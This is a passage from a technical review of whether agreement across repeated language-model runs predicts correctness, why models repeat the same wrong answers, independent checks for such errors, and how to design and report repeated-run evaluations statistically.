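| gpt-4.1-nano | GPQA | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 |
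| gpt-4.1-mini | GPQA | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, step by step | GPQA | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 |
| gpt-4.1 | GPQA | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | AIME | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | AIME | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, step by step | AIME | 0.61 | 44% | 0.58 |
| gpt-4.1 | AIME | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

The largest model, gpt-4.1, gave the most consistent answers on GPQA but was no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini. In 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of the runs agreed, and the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. The published totals imply an error rate of about 65% in the remaining results, so strong agreement predicted correctness only weakly. On 28% of the questions, every student who ran gpt-4.1 got a wrong answer that at least 80% of the runs agreed on, even though the students had written their own prompts.

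*Calibration error* measures how far a confidence score differs from the actual chance of being right. The tester sorts the questions into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the fraction of right answers. If band $b$ has $n_b$ of the $N$ questions, an average confidence of $c_b$ and a fraction $a_b$ of right answers, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

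Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, the average modal share is 0.95 and 65% of the answers are right. On the other 40, the average modal share is 0.50 and 45% are right. The gaps between modal share and accuracy are 0.30 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its fraction of the questions gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.20.

On GPQA, gpt-4.1 had a calibration error of 0.41, the worst of the six set-ups. This equals the gap between its average modal share (0.89) and its fraction of right answers (0.48). A tester with some marked answers could remove much of this error by lowering every score, but the adjusted scores would be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

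### Answering only when the runs agree

A *risk-coverage curve* shows how well a score picks out the right answers. The tester ranks the questions by agreement and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. Coverage is the fraction of questions kept, and risk is the error rate among them. If the score is useful, risk falls steeply as coverage shrinks. When gpt-4.1-mini reasoned step by step on GPQA, keeping the 59% of results with a modal share of at least 0.8 lowered the error rate from 42% to 28%. For gpt-4.1, the same threshold kept 77% of results and lowered the error rate only from 52% to 48%.

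Ding found agreement more useful for saving computation than for deciding which answers to trust. Stopping early once the runs agreed used 60% fewer runs on average with no rise in errors. Sending questions with low agreement to a larger model worked less well, reaching at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for using gpt-4.1-mini on every question.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports better results on easier questions with mostly newer models. The models answered 200 multi-fact questions from HotpotQA and could search a set of documents. Mehta compared taking a majority vote of three runs with answering only when all three agreed.

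| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | When all three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting hardly helped because many errors recurred across the runs. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that set the model on a wrong course. Requiring agreement raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three models, but it also discarded many correct answers. By the table's figures, Claude's majority answer would have been right on about 73% of the questions it skipped.

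For Gemini, unanimous answers were barely more accurate than the rest. The marking may partly explain this. Mehta's program compared strings of text and rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers that it marked wrong were right.

### Option order and the limits of the audit

A model's answers to a multiple-choice question can also agree because it tends to choose certain positions. Ding tested 48 GPQA questions, 12 with the correct answer at each letter, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of questions with gpt-4.1-mini and 56% with gpt-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread.

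Shuffling also lowered gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%. A preference for certain letters can't easily explain this, because it should lower accuracy about as much in the original order, where the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters. Chance may account for part of the drop, since there were so few questions.

The audit has other limits. The models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones. The students may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or dates. When Ding reran 48 of the questions with recorded versions, gpt-4.1 again had a higher average modal share than gpt-4.1-mini (0.89 to 0.82) and the same accuracy (48%), but the rerun was too small to confirm that gpt-4.1's agreement was less informative. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

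The 48% error rate comes from prompts that didn't ask gpt-4.1 to reason step by step. Only gpt-4.1-mini received a version that did. Without written working, the runs have less opportunity to take different routes to an answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness. Ding did not test reasoning models, and *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning can make errors more concentrated.

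### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether agreement or stated confidence is the better guide. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared them in three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. The table gives the AUROC of each signal in their study, with eight runs, and in Mehta's, with five:

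| Models and questions | Agreement | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HotpotQA | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5, HotpotQA | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, HotpotQA | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Three reasoning models, mathematics | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Three reasoning models, science and engineering | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Three reasoning models, humanities | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

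Mehta found a model's stated confidence close to useless for predicting correctness, while Del and colleagues found it slightly better than agreement. The difference may come partly from how they asked for it. Mehta requested a rating in a separate call after each run, whereas Del and colleagues requested it along with the answer and told the model to reflect on its certainty. Del and colleagues' models also wrote out long reasoning first, which may have exposed uncertainty that their ratings then reflected.

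Agreement is also a coarser measure than stated confidence when there are few runs. With two runs, the modal share can only be 0.5 or 1, so many questions tie, while stated confidence can take any value from 0 to 100. In mathematics, the AUROC of agreement rose from 0.71 with two runs to 0.79 with eight. With only two runs, the average of agreement and stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.84 in mathematics and 0.80 in science and engineering, higher than either signal alone with eight runs.

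Ding's comparison of agreement with stated confidence is inconclusive. On 50 GPQA questions with gpt-4.1-mini, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for stated confidence, but the margins of error were wide and overlapped. A program could extract the stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions, and for only 3 of 50 AIME problems. Combining agreement, stated confidence and the model's own true-or-false verdict gave the lowest calibration error, 0.13.

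A confidence signal can separate easy questions from hard ones without showing which of several answers to the same question is right. Bahuguna measured the odds Qwen2.5 7B assigned to its chosen answer letter over the next most likely letter. Across all the questions, the odds exceeded about 22,000 to 1 for 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. When Bahuguna compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

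### When agreement was informative

The strongest evidence from recent models comes from Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about finance, mostly from professional exams, and compared the answers to each question and three altered versions of it. The odds of an error were about eight times as high when the answers disagreed. The table sets this result beside others, with some of the error rates calculated from the published totals:

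| Model and test | High agreement means | Share with high agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | Consistency score of at least 0.8 | 90% | 6% | 34% |
| GPT-5, HotpotQA | Three runs of three | 55% | 12% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, HotpotQA | Three runs of three | 65% | 27% | 30% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, step by step, GPQA | At least 80% of 50 runs | 59% | 28% | 62% |
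| gpt-4.1, GPQA | At least 80% of 50 runs | 77% | 48% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | At least 75% of 64 runs | 30% | 47% | 70% |
| Llama-3 8B, GPQA | At least 75% of 64 runs | 18% | 71% | 68% |

Agreement among a model's answers predicts correctness only if the model has some ability on the questions. Llama-3 8B did barely better than guessing on GPQA, and its answers with strong agreement were no more accurate than the others. But a larger model's agreement isn't always more informative. In a small check on Claude models, Ding found that answers with strong agreement were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for the larger Opus 4.7.

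Agreement also predicted correctness better when there were many possible wrong answers. In all six of Ding's set-ups, the correlation with correctness was higher on AIME, where a wrong answer can be any of 999 numbers, than on GPQA, where there are only three wrong options. Written reasoning seems to help too. In a direct comparison on GPQA, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.38 when gpt-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, although the increase was only borderline significant.

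Agreement also predicts correctness less well when the questions are all about equally hard, because much of its predictive value comes from separating hard questions from easy ones. Overall, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 45 percentage points higher on questions where it repeated the same few steps than on those where its steps varied widely. Among questions that most models got right, Gemini's gap was only 16.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's disappeared.

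Even under good conditions, strong agreement can leave most errors undetected. In the finance test, only 6% of the answers with strong agreement were wrong, but there were so many such answers that they accounted for 60% of all errors. Pinhanez and colleagues got a more extreme result for llama-3.3-70b, where about nine in ten errors recurred in nearly every run. Zhang and colleagues recommend marking a small sample of answers in each new subject before relying on agreement, to find out how many errors it would miss.

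## Why models repeat the same wrong answer

If a model gives the same wrong answer, 0.83 mm, in every run of the beam question, asking it again won't reveal the mistake. A *consistent error* is a wrong answer that a model gives in all or nearly all runs. The runs use different random draws, but they share the same question and the same parameters, which come from the same training data. Nearly every run will use the wrong formula if the training data contained the formula for clamped ends far more often than the one for simple supports, or if the model takes "rests on a support at each end" to mean that the ends are clamped.

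### What repeated runs have in common

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error its runs share. They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. Fifteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 problems. Errors count in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10,000 for a true value of 1,000 has an error of 1. The error of run $k$ on question $j$ is

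$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average error over all questions, $c_j$ is the extra error that all its runs share on question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is the random error left over in run $k$. Averaging many runs shrinks only the random error. If the true value is 1,000 and the runs scatter around 10,000, the average of thirty runs will be close to 10,000.

For the median model, the shared part $c_j$ made up 90.6% of the variance in errors. If $\rho$ is this share, $N$ runs are worth only

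$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 30 runs and a $\rho$ of 0.906, that is 1.1. Averaging 30 runs lowered the typical error by a median of 1.7%. If the runs had scattered evenly around the true value instead, it would have lowered the error by 74% to 79%.

Changing how much the answers varied had little effect on their shared error. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 roughly quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the error of their average by only about 1%. When copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread shrank by 93% but the shared error stayed the same.

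These figures probably overstate the problem for current models on ordinary calculations. The models tested were small, their reasoning modes were off, and one prompt required the answer before the reasoning. Estimation also depends heavily on memorized quantities, which are likely to be the same in every run.

### Errors that more runs do not reveal

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's greedy answer to a question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a *self-consistent error* only if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

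They then tested how well several methods could tell such errors from right answers. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Method | Errors that vary between runs | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own true-or-false verdict | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal values | 0.92 | 0.79 |

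Semantic entropy had an AUROC below 0.5, the level of chance, in six of eight combinations of model and question set. This follows almost entirely from the definition of a self-consistent error, which has an entropy of about zero, the lowest possible value. A right answer can tie with such an error but can't have lower entropy. If 92% of right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is half of 92%, or 0.46. The weaker results of the other methods are more informative, because those methods don't compare runs.

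Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors, so repeating a question could reveal a smaller share of their errors. The models are now old, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, but Pinhanez and colleagues' results for llama-3.3-70b fit the same pattern. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possible causes.

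### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models differ from other models in many ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off, and keeping the parameters, prompts and sampling settings the same. The study ran eight model configurations eight times on each of 1,171 questions, which produced 74,944 answers. The configurations were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with reasoning on and off, and four other models.

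The main measure is the *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a question, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This index is pairwise agreement computed from the wrong answers alone. Suppose five of eight runs are wrong, and four of those five give 0.83 mm. The four matching answers contribute 4 × 3 = 12, the single one 1 × 0 = 0, and the denominator is 5 × 4 = 20, so the index is 12/20 = 0.6. If all five wrong answers were different, the index would be 0, and the right answer would easily win a vote with its three runs.

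Althoubi averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong answers:

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC, another mathematics competition | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
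| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched more often when reasoning was on. Four of the ten differences are too uncertain to be evidence on their own, and all ten come from two models, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce ten differences in the same direction.

Part of the increase could have come from a difference in which questions the index covered. The 8B model gave two or more wrong answers to only 25 of the MATH-500 problems with reasoning on, compared with 117 when it was off, and those 25 may be harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.124.

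Althoubi also argues from the number of different answers, which fell by a third or more on the mathematics tests with reasoning on, for example from 522 to 339 for the 8B model on MATH-500. This argument is weaker, because a model that is right more often will give fewer different answers even if its errors are as scattered as before.

Reasoning also makes errors less common, which matters more to most users. A majority vote can go wrong mainly on questions that fewer than half of the runs answer correctly. These questions made up an average of 36.9% of each test with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The share fell much more in mathematics than in science. For the 8B model, it fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME, but only from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA.

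The two effects roughly cancel, so voting helps about as much with reasoning as without it. On MATH-500, a vote among eight runs closed about a quarter of the gap between single-run accuracy and 100% in both cases. Agreement was a slightly worse guide to correctness with reasoning on. On the other four tests combined, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model.

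This seems to conflict with Ding's finding that agreement was more informative when gpt-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, but the two studies made different comparisons. Ding compared a prompt that asked for working with one that didn't. Althoubi compared short working with long working, since Qwen3-8B still wrote about 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem with its reasoning mode off, compared with about 5,250 with it on. Some working may let the runs take different routes, and much longer working may lead them back to the same answer.

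If a vote fails because the runs share a mistake, giving more weight to the runs in which the model seems more confident may not help. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing this on eight models and five tests, a total of 280 combinations. None was significantly better than plain majority voting after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time.

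High confidence can even be a sign that an answer is wrong. When Althoubi combined six signals to predict whether the 8B model was right, a high probability for the tokens of the final answer made the answer more likely to be judged right with reasoning off, but less likely with reasoning on. Althoubi's explanation is that the model settles on an answer during its reasoning, before writing it down, so the probability shows how firmly the model has settled rather than whether the answer is right.

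### Stable gene lists

Language models made consistent errors in a genetics data analysis described in *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026). The test used a table of results from DESeq2, a program researchers use to compare the activity of thousands of genes in two kinds of tissue. For each gene, the table gives the size of the difference and a p-value adjusted for the number of genes tested. Riasat asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to select genes from the table, ten times per prompt at a temperature of 0.

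Each model returned practically the same list in every run. That is unsurprising at temperature 0, and it doesn't show how much the lists would vary under ordinary sampling. The table gives the Jaccard index between each model's list and the reference list from DESeq2:

| Task | Reference list | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes with an adjusted p-value up to 0.05 | No genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
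| Genes between 0.05 and 0.10 | 35 genes | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Best 20 of 127 borderline genes | The 20 lowest adjusted p-values | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The errors are clearest in the second task because it only requires filtering one column. Gemini's list included all 35 correct genes and, based on its index of 0.28, about 90 others. That total of about 125 is close to the 127 genes with values between 0.05 and 0.15, so the model may have omitted the upper limit in every run.

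The third task is weaker evidence because the prompt specified both the size of the difference and the adjusted p-value as criteria, while the reference list uses only the p-value. GPT-5.2's list shared just five genes with the reference, perhaps because the model followed the instructions. Gemini's perfect score may mean that it ignored the size of the difference.

Riasat also compared two wordings of the third task, and each wording again produced stable lists. Gemini's lists for the two wordings shared three of 20 genes, GPT-5.2's shared 17, and Claude's were identical. Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent but acknowledges that they differ in emphasis. In one, the model is told to use both criteria, and in the other it is told to rank "PRIMARILY by effect size", so a careful analyst would probably also return different lists. The comparison shows that a change of emphasis can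 lead a model to give a different stable list, but it is not a fair test of rewording that keeps the meaning.

Claude's zeros may reflect a fault in the set-up rather than poor reasoning. In a separate ranking task, it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. Invented names would be likely if Claude hadn't received the full table. The paper describes the table as the models' only input and rules out the use of tools, but it doesn't state whether the prompt contained the table as text or as an attached file. Whatever the cause, agreement between the runs didn't reveal the problem, though a program could have found it by looking up each name in the table.

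### How many errors pass a consistency check

Zhang and colleagues tested a consistency check on finance questions by comparing answers across altered versions of each question. The check lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 1,213 of the 2,014 errors still passed it.

A stricter check would have caught few of these. Of all answers, 5.2% were wrong but passed at the usual consistency threshold of 0.8, and 5.05% were wrong but still passed when the threshold was perfect consistency. Zhang and colleagues also report that 942 of the 1,213 errors had identical answers in every version. These figures don't quite match, since perfect consistency should mean identical answers, but both imply that about half of all errors were completely stable.

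The proportion of errors that passed the check varied greatly between question sets. It was 48% on the easier of two sets from the exam for financial analysts, and 83% on FinQA, where the model has to find figures in a table and calculate a number. The FinQA result is surprising because free-form answers can be wrong in more ways. The models may often have picked the same wrong figure from the table, but a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

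The total number of errors is also less impressive than it looks, because the study counted each of its 800 questions again for every kind of alteration and set-up. A question that a model always got wrong could therefore count as many errors.

### What another model can reveal

A second model has different parameters, so it may not share the first one's mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

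*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly known connection. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models that give the correct answer to those questions will all be marked wrong.

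The 9.6% and the 60% measure different things. Suppose one model is consistently wrong on 20 questions. A second model is right on ten of them, gives the same wrong answer on six and a different wrong answer on four. They match on 60% of the questions that both get wrong, but they disagree on 14 of the 20, so comparing them exposes 70% of the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues' figure is also lower because the second model was larger and the questions were not multiple-choice.

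Some wrong options are so tempting that unrelated models often choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, five times per question. After the correction, pairs of models still shared more errors than chance would predict, averaging roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 means they always fail together with the same answer.

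They also looked for a way to pick models that fail differently, by compressing the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts and treating two models as similar if their texts compressed well together. The score for shared errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the texts made no difference by itself (0.141 and 0.139). So a user who wants an independent second opinion can't rely on choosing a model whose answers seem different in content.

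When several models agree, their answer can be very reliable in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies answer each question once. On MATH-500, all four agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those shared answers were right. On GPQA, only 76.9% of unanimous answers were right. Some of the shared mistakes came from following a common convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. Ding also found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same confident wrong answer on GPQA.

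Liu's figure for GPQA may be lower than it would be in normal use. A vote among the four models was right on only 37% of the questions, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 63% in Althoubi's test. Something in Liu's set-up, such as a limit on response length, probably lowered the models' accuracy.

Combining models is more useful for flagging answers that may be wrong than for choosing an answer. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams of identical models, but no mixture clearly beat the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best of them alone answered 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

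### Checks that go beyond asking again

A check can expose a consistent error only if it doesn't repeat the step that went wrong. The model may have answered 0.83 mm because it understood the supports correctly but remembered the wrong formula, or because it misread the question as describing clamped ends and used the right formula for those.

| Check | If the model remembers the wrong formula | If it misreads the supports |
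|---|---|---|
| Ten more runs | Misses the error | Misses the error |
| Running the formula as code | Misses it | Misses it |
| Checking the units | Misses it | Misses it |
| Deriving the answer from the bending equation | Finds it | Misses it, if the same model sets up the equation |
| Comparing the forces at the supports with the question | Finds it | Finds it, if someone else reads the question |
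| Looking up the formula in a handbook | Finds it | Finds it, if someone compares the handbook's drawing with the question |

**A different method** helps if the original method caused the mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this by having models translate programming tasks into precise logical descriptions. When two descriptions in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. Using two different languages lowered these figures to 21.9% and 5.7%. Changing the language changes how the model expresses the task but not how it understands the task, which may be why many shared errors remained.

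Two methods can look independent and still share a definition. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs that counted satellites using different programming languages and data structures. Both gave the same seven totals, but three were wrong, one by a factor of more than four. The programs used the same list of status codes, and whoever wrote the list had misread the catalogue.

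Running code eliminates arithmetic slips, but majority voting already removes many of those. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in an estimate and let a program multiply them. The share of estimates that were more than 100 times too high or too low rose from 51.5% to 66.9%, because the models chose the wrong factors.

Code is more useful when it lets us compare the model's solution with something independent of it. Liu ran programs from several models on the same inputs. When all the programs behaved alike, 95.2% passed a separate set of tests, compared with 52.9% when their behaviour differed. Tests a model writes for its own code are less dependable. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts to write programs for finite element analysis, a method for simulating stress in structures. The models had tested their own code, but in 71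 cases the program and the calculation used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. *LQCDMaster* (2026) found a similar problem in particle physics, where several programs ran and passed their checks but gave different numbers from code written by experts.

**Unit checks** are quick, but they would rarely help with current models. *EngTrace* (2025) includes a review of 137 wrong answers that four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, gave to engineering problems. Almost none of the errors were in units or dimensions, and few were in signs. A unit check also can't distinguish the two beam formulas, because both give a length.

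Checking the answer against the physical situation is more powerful. The formula for clamped ends implies that each support resists the beam's rotation with a moment of PL/8, which is 5 kilonewton-metres here. A beam that simply rests on its supports can't have such a moment at its ends, so the answer of 0.83 mm doesn't fit the beam in the question. This check requires more knowledge than repeating the prompt, but it can expose the wrong answer even if every model agrees on it.

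A source can settle a disputed formula or value if it doesn't contain the same mistake. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) discusses this problem in scientific data that programs have collected from published papers. If one paper has a misprint, the correct values in other papers will outnumber it. But if many papers copied the same wrong value or misunderstood the same unit, the wrong value can become the majority, and then no statistical method can distinguish it from the correct one. The remedy is to trace where the values came from or test them against physical laws.

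Even people who read the source directly can get it wrong. After the error in the satellite totals was discovered, the people responsible used the catalogue's documentation to correct the status codes, but misread two of the codes. The new automatic checks didn't detect the mistake, which was found only through another line-by-line reading of the definitions.

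## Designing and reporting a repeated-run test

Before looking for an independent check, a tester needs to know whether the model consistently gives one answer or gives several. Five matching answers are too few to show this, because a model that often gives other answers can easily produce five matches in a row.

### What identical answers prove

If a model gives an answer with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all give it is $p^n$. With a $p$ of 0.6, five runs all match 8% of the time. To find the lowest $p$ that remains plausible after $n$ identical answers, set $p^n$ equal to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

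$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

A model with a lower $p$ would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so $p_{\min}$ is a one-sided 95% confidence bound on the modal share.

| Identical answers | Modal share is at least | Other answers make up at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 100 of 100 | 97% | 3% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% | 1% |

For large $n$, the last column is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a model gives a different answer in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester therefore needs about 300 runs that all give the same answer. A single different answer weakens the bound considerably. Nine matching answers in ten, the standard that Pinhanez and colleagues call "0.99-consistency", support only a modal share above 61%.

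When the answers are mixed, the textbook 95% interval for a proportion $\hat p$ is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it works badly with little data. If all ten answers match, the interval has no width, as if the result were certain. If eight match, it runs from 0.55 to an impossible 1.05. In their simulations, the textbook interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 data points. One alternative they recommend is the *Wilson interval*, which stays between 0 and 1:

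$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. If eight of ten answers match, the interval for the true modal share is 0.49 to 0.94.

### More runs or more questions

A tester with an answer key often wants a model's average score on a whole test, and has to choose between running each question more often and adding questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample of all those the tester could have asked. The score then varies for two reasons: another sample of questions might be easier or harder, and the model might do better or worse on the same questions in another run. For $N$ questions with $K$ runs each,

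$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

The between-question variance $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the model's success rate differs from question to question. The within-question variance $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the questions, where $p$ is the model's success rate on a given question.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of half the questions on a 100-question test and a 50% chance of solving each of the others. The success rates are each 0.2 from their mean of 0.7, so the between-question variance $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.04. The within-question variance is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17. With one run, the score has a variance of (0.04 + 0.17)/100, which gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Ten runs lower the standard error to 2.4 points, but no number of runs can lower it below 2.0. A single run of 1,000 such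 questions takes as many calls as ten runs of 100 and has a standard error of 1.4 points.

New questions are therefore the better purchase if they cost nothing, but writing and checking them can be expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of runs when a new question costs $c_q$ and a run costs $c_r$:

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_r}}$$

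If a question costs as much as 25 runs, the invented test needs about ten runs per question. The paper reanalyses the LeetCode results from the earlier study of 16 models, where the ratio of the two variances was typically about 0.28, compared with 4.25 in the invented test. At the same prices, those tests need only two or three runs per question. About 80% of the problems had five passes or five failures, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. These results were collected at a temperature of 0.3, and repetition may help more at higher temperatures.

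Two or three runs per question are enough for a rough estimate of both the variance between questions, $\sigma_b^2$, and the variance between runs of the same question, $\sigma_w^2$. The variance of the questions' mean scores over $K$ runs overestimates $\sigma_b^2$ because it includes some variation between runs, so the tester has to subtract $\sigma_w^2/K$.

A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 answers from ten runs of 100 questions as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 2.4. *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses* reanalyses a paper from the medical journal JAMA and finds that ignoring the correlation between repeated answers led to misleading statements about statistical significance.

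The right standard error also depends on how the score will be used. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on the wider set of questions it represents. A company that will only run the same 100 jobs can ignore the between-question term, which leaves a standard error of 1.3 points after ten runs.

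Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores more stable. Suppose a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, each rate becomes 0 or 1, which removes the within-question variance but triples the between-question variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error from one run stays the same, but repeating the run no longer reduces it.

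### Comparing two models

Extra runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions than for testing one model alone. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of the effect of difficulty, but not the variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually made up the larger part of the variation left in these differences.

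HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. If a tester runs two models on it once each and compares only their totals, Wang estimates that the difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant when each model solves about half the problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller's formula can also show in advance whether a test is worth running. In one example with 198 questions, increasing the number of runs from one to ten lowers the smallest difference a tester would detect 80% of the time from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 because of an arithmetic error that makes the between-question variance of the difference 1/9 instead of 1/12.

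### Adding wordings

The same approach extends to rewording. If a tester asks each of $N$ questions in $V$ wordings and runs each wording $K$ times,

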